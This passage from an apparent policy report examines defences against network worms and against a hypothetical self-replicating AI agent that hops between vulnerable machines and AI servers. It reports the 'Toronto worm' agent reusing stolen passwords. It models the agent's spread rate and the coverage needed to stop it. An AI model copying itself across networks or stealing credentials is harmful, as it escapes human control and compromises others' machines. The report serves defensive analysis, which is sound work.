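Protecting somewhat fewer machines than the threshold requires still prevents most infections. The threshold is much higher for fast worms. Stopping Witty this way would have required protecting more than 98 percent of the machines it could infect. Defenders can lower the threshold by cleaning infected machines quickly. If they halve the time that machines stay infected, an R of 4 drops to 2, and protecting half of the machines is enough.

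An AI agent with a long hop time is harder to stop this way, because having fewer targets lengthens only its searches. Let f be the share of its time that the agent spends searching before anybody protects anything. With the hop formula used earlier for AI agents, the threshold becomes

v > (R − 1) / (R − 1 + f).

A classic worm spends all its time searching, so f is 1 and the threshold is again 1 − 1/R. For an agent with an R of 4, the required coverage is 86 percent if the agent spends half its time searching and 97 percent if it spends a tenth.

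### A firewall that was on by default

Windows XP came with a firewall from the start, but users had to switch it on. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update that turned the firewall on and kept the computer's ports closed except when a program was using them. The firewall blocked incoming traffic "in almost all configurations", according to CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004). A worm on the internet couldn't exploit a flaw in a Windows service if it couldn't connect to that service.

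The security company Symantec counted the machines scanning for new botnet victims. CRN's *Symantec* reports that the daily average fell from 30,000 in the first half of 2004 to 5,000 in the second. Most of the drop came in mid-August, within two weeks of the update's release, and was mainly in scanning of two ports. The new firewall blocked one of those ports and opened the other only to nearby machines.

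Given the timing, the update probably caused much of the drop, though not necessarily by preventing infections. Service Pack 2 also limited how many unanswered connection attempts a computer could have under way at once, which slowed scanning by machines that were still infected. A hijacked computer that isn't scanning can still belong to a botnet. In early 2005 the Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer researchers, estimated that botnets contained up to a million machines.

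*The End of the Worm Era* (Seltzer, 2006) reports that computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 2 accounted for 3 percent of removals by Microsoft's malware removal tool in March 2006, while those running older versions of XP accounted for 63 percent. Computers with the update therefore had a lower infection rate, unless those with older versions outnumbered them by more than 20 to one. In the first half of 2007, their infection rate was about a fifth of the rate for XP without any service pack, according to figures in *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Rains).

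The firewall can't explain all of that difference. People who had ignored a major free update for three years were probably careless in other ways, and much of the malware of 2007 arrived by email or relied on tricking the user, which a firewall doesn't prevent. Service Pack 2 also contained many other security changes. The comparison is good evidence that the service pack as a whole helped, but it doesn't show how much the firewall contributed.

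### Why large worms became rare

Sasser, which spread in May 2004 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in April, was the last of the big Windows worms of that period. A year later, a Microsoft manager attributed the lull to the firewall, automatic updates and wider use of antivirus software. Naraine (2005), in *Sasser*, also quotes several sceptics, including an analyst who called the lull a coincidence. Marc Maiffret of the security company eEye pointed out that there had been only about five major worms in five years, so a year without one was not unusual.

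Maiffret was right at the time, because if major worms appear at random about once a year, 37 percent of years have none. But the next worm of comparable size, Conficker, didn't appear until November 2008. At the old rate, a gap of four and a half years had about a 1 percent chance of occurring, so luck is a poor explanation.

Maiffret also suggested that criminals had lost interest in worms, because a noisy outbreak makes people patch the holes that criminals want to use. This probably explains part of the decline. In the year after Sasser, Microsoft published 32 bulletins about critical flaws that attackers could exploit without any action by the user, yet nobody used those flaws to build a major worm. But a change of motive doesn't explain why scanning of two particular ports fell within weeks of the firewall's arrival. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline of worms by lone hackers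 to better security.

Home routers helped too. Seltzer noted that even a simple router would have stopped most worms of the time. More homes were buying routers in those years, but no study separates their effect from the firewall's, since both protected the same computers from the same attacks.

The evidence for automatic updates is weaker. By May 2005, 200 million customers were receiving patches automatically. Microsoft also said that recovery took 38 days after the Blaster worm in 2003 but five after Sasser. However, the worms differed, and Microsoft had also become faster at publishing instructions and a removal tool.

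The safer defaults gave only partial protection against Conficker, a worm that exploited a flaw in a Windows service used for sharing files and printers. eWeek's *Are We Ready for the Windows Server Worm?* explains that computers were exposed if the owner had disabled the firewall or turned on sharing, though sharing exposed them only to the networks they shared with. The worm still infected millions of machines, partly because it could also spread through weak passwords and USB sticks. The firewall would similarly block an AI agent connecting from the internet, but would do less once the agent controlled a machine on the same network.

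### Product laws in Britain and the European Union

Since 29 April 2024, companies selling smart devices to British consumers have not been allowed to use the same default password on every unit. They must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long the product will receive security updates. The password rule targets the weakness that Mirai exploited.

No published study seems to have measured whether the British law has reduced infections. It probably hasn't had a large effect on the world's botnets. If 3 percent of the devices vulnerable to a worm were in Britain, protecting all of them would only lower R from 4 to 3.88. The benefit would be much larger if manufacturers stopped using shared passwords in every country to avoid making a separate British version.

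The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of hardware and software to design products securely, handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. The law entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of it does not apply until 11 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. These duties started more than a year before the technical rules, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Reporting may help others react sooner, but it does not itself fix vulnerable devices.

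Products already on the market before December 2027 are mostly exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act's technical rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says manufacturers must report exploited flaws even in products they no longer support, but have to handle vulnerabilities only during the support period. NCSC Ireland says the duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts for a product's full operational life, which is misleading for a camera that stays in use for years after support ends.

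Even if every device sold after December 2027 were secure, half of the old stock would still be in use in late 2032, assuming the seven-year average lifetime used earlier for routers. The law could eventually reduce the density of vulnerable devices more than cleaning up any single botnet, but it will come too late to help against an outbreak in the next few years.

### Router bans and a voluntary label in the United States

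In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they go on sale in the United States, stopped approving new models of consumer router made abroad. The FCC (2026) cited attacks on American households and infrastructure through foreign-made routers as one reason. People can keep their old routers, and shops can keep selling models the agency had already approved.

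The agency has placed similar restrictions on foreign-made drones, power inverters and advanced robots, including robot vacuums. *Covered List Roundup* also describes a rule against certain components from listed companies, in force since 13 October 2026. The agency used the rule that month to keep two products off the market.

These rules are a poor substitute for a security standard because they depend on where a product comes from, not on how easy it is to break into. A router with an easily guessed password is equally vulnerable wherever it is assembled. Manufacturers can get an exemption, but *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) lists the conditions as disclosing their suppliers and owners and planning to move production to the United States. ASUS received an exemption until March 2028, while TP-Link was still waiting for one in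 September.

The ban might even increase the density of vulnerable devices. In WSOC TV's *Inside the FCC ban on foreign-made robovacs, routers and drones* (2026), Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, said that shoppers could face fewer choices and delays to new products. If people keep old routers longer as a result, more of those routers will still be in use after their updates end. The original rules would also have barred software updates for foreign-made routers after 1 March 2027. The Record's *FCC pushes ban on security updates for foreign-made routers, drones to 2029* reports that the agency postponed the cut-off to at least January 2029 after opposition from the technology industry. If the cut-off took effect, any flaw discovered in those routers afterwards would remain unpatched until the owner replaced the router.

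The Cyber Trust Mark, a US security label for smart devices, is still not in shops. Shoppers can scan an accompanying code to see how long the manufacturer promises updates. In November 2026 the FCC was proposing the label's design and rules for checking products after sale (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). The deadline for public comments is 23 December (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). One FCC commissioner hopes that labelled products will go on sale within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The label is voluntary, so the makers of the cheapest and least secure television boxes have little reason to apply for it.

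### Blocked ports and warnings

An internet provider can block incoming connections to a port for all its customers. This protects them against every flaw in the service behind that port, including flaws they have never heard of. It is practical only for ports that few households need to leave open to the internet.

The WannaCry worm provided some evidence that port blocking works. Chinese security companies reported in 2017 that, after earlier worms, several internet providers had blocked the port WannaCry used for their home customers. The network that connects China's universities had not blocked it, and universities were among the country's most prominent victims. The comparison is weak because universities differ from homes in many ways and the network's operator disputed how many universities the worm had reached. Nobody seems to have tested port blocking in a trial with randomly chosen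 customers.

Researchers have tested warnings much more carefully, including those that sped up patching after Heartbleed. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) sent different kinds of warning about exposed industrial equipment, badly configured firewalls and servers that attackers could misuse to amplify their traffic. The most effective kind, a detailed message sent directly to the operator, got an additional 11 percent of contacts to fix the problem compared with no warning, but most contacts still did nothing.

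In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent 1,754 warnings about exposed devices with flaws that ransomware groups were known to use. Owners patched, shielded or disconnected 852 of the devices, or 49 percent, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how many owners would have acted without a warning.

If warnings protected an additional 11 percent of vulnerable machines, they would reduce R only from 4 to about 3.6. They are cheap enough to be worth sending, but they can't stop an outbreak by themselves unless R is already close to one. Warnings should work best for capable hosts, since the owner of a hijacked TV box may be hard to reach and often can't fix it.

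### Devices that outlive their updates

Windows XP was still running on about a quarter of desktop computers when Microsoft ended support for it in April 2014, more than twelve years after its release. But machines that are still supported can be the main problem. When WannaCry spread in 2017, nearly all of its known victims ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had already released a patch for.

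Longer support would leave fewer household devices without updates. If devices last seven years on average, about 75 percent of those in use are more than two years old and would be unsupported if support ended after two years. Five years of support would reduce the unsupported share to 49 percent, and ten years would reduce it to 24 percent. These estimates depend on the assumed seven-year lifetime, and an update protects a device only if the device installs it.

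Recalls have achieved little so far. After Mirai's attacks in October 2016, the Chinese manufacturer Xiongmai, whose parts were in many of the hijacked cameras, offered to recall up to 10,000 of them in the United States. Even a full return would have covered at most 5 percent of the devices Mirai controlled in September. Most owners had little reason to return their camera, because it still worked and they didn't know it was involved.

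Organisations can order their own staff to replace equipment. In February 2026, CISA told US civilian agencies to remove unsupported routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of their networks, with deadlines of 12 to 18 months. It is too early to measure the result. There is no published measurement of a drop in infections from a comparable scheme for households. A scheme that paid people to replace a $40 television box would have to make sure they didn't buy another insecure one.

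### Barriers inside organisations

A company can divide its network into segments and allow only a few necessary connections between them. An agent that breaks into an office laptop can then attack the other machines in that segment, but it has to find a permitted connection to go further.

The reproduction number applies to network segments as well as to machines, so the barriers between segments can be imperfect as long as each infected segment infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose a company has 50 segments with 20 vulnerable machines each. In an undivided network, an agent could eventually take over all 1,000. If each infected segment infects an average of 0.5 others before staff isolate it, an intrusion reaches two segments on average, or 40 machines. If that average is two, the agent typically takes over about 800 machines if the intrusion doesn't die out early.

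Shared passwords can let malware get past both segmentation and patching. NotPetya collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to enter others, including ones patched against EternalBlue. In a company where the same administrator account worked everywhere, one unpatched computer could be enough for it to infect the whole network. The remedy is to give each machine its own administrator password and each employee access to as few machines as possible. This should also hinder AI agents, since the Toronto worm could enter some of its targets only with passwords from other machines.

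Guan and colleagues recommend keeping the number of programs on each machine small, because each program can add weaknesses. An organisation with too few staff to fix everything should start with its capable hosts, especially AI servers open to the internet without a password. Changing a setting is often enough to close such a server.

Suppose 300 such servers are open worldwide and no other reachable machine can run the agent's model. An agent with 50-minute hops, a 33 percent success rate and 4,000 probes per second would spend a little over half its time searching. If its copies lasted ten hours on average, R would be 1.8, and owners would have to close about 60 percent of the servers to stop it. If copies lasted ten days, as long as companies typically take to detect an intrusion, R would be about 43, and owners would have to close all but about four of the 300. Protecting servers in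 advance therefore achieves much more when intrusions are also detected quickly.

### Can these measures stop an agent with many attacks?

Guan and colleagues object, correctly, that patching a single weakness doesn't stop an agent that can try many attacks. In the earlier example of ten independent weaknesses, each on 5 percent of devices, fixing one on every device only lowered the share of devices the agent could break into from 40 to 37 percent.

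A firewall blocks all attacks that need an incoming connection, including those that use flaws nobody has found yet. If an agent could break into 40 percent of devices, hiding half of all devices behind firewalls would reduce that to 20 percent, however many weaknesses the hidden ones have. If the agent's R is 3 and depends mainly on how quickly it finds targets, defenders could push R below one by hiding a little over two thirds of the devices or by removing eight of the ten weaknesses from every device.

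Removing the worst devices also deals with many weaknesses at once. In the first half of 2007, Microsoft's removal tool found malware on only one in 216 computers, but it removed an average of 2.2 infections from each infected computer. If infections struck computers independently, hardly any would have had more than one. This suggests that a small share of computers had a disproportionate share of the infections, though it doesn't prove that weaknesses cluster on neglected machines, because some malware installs other malware.

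The reply to Guan and colleagues has limits. A firewall is software and can have flaws of its own, like the one Witty exploited. An agent can also get past a firewall with a deceptive email, or through a device that connects outwards, as Kimwolf did. Once inside, it can attack every device that relied on the firewall and had no other protection. Hiding devices therefore works best if each one is also hard to break into from inside the network.
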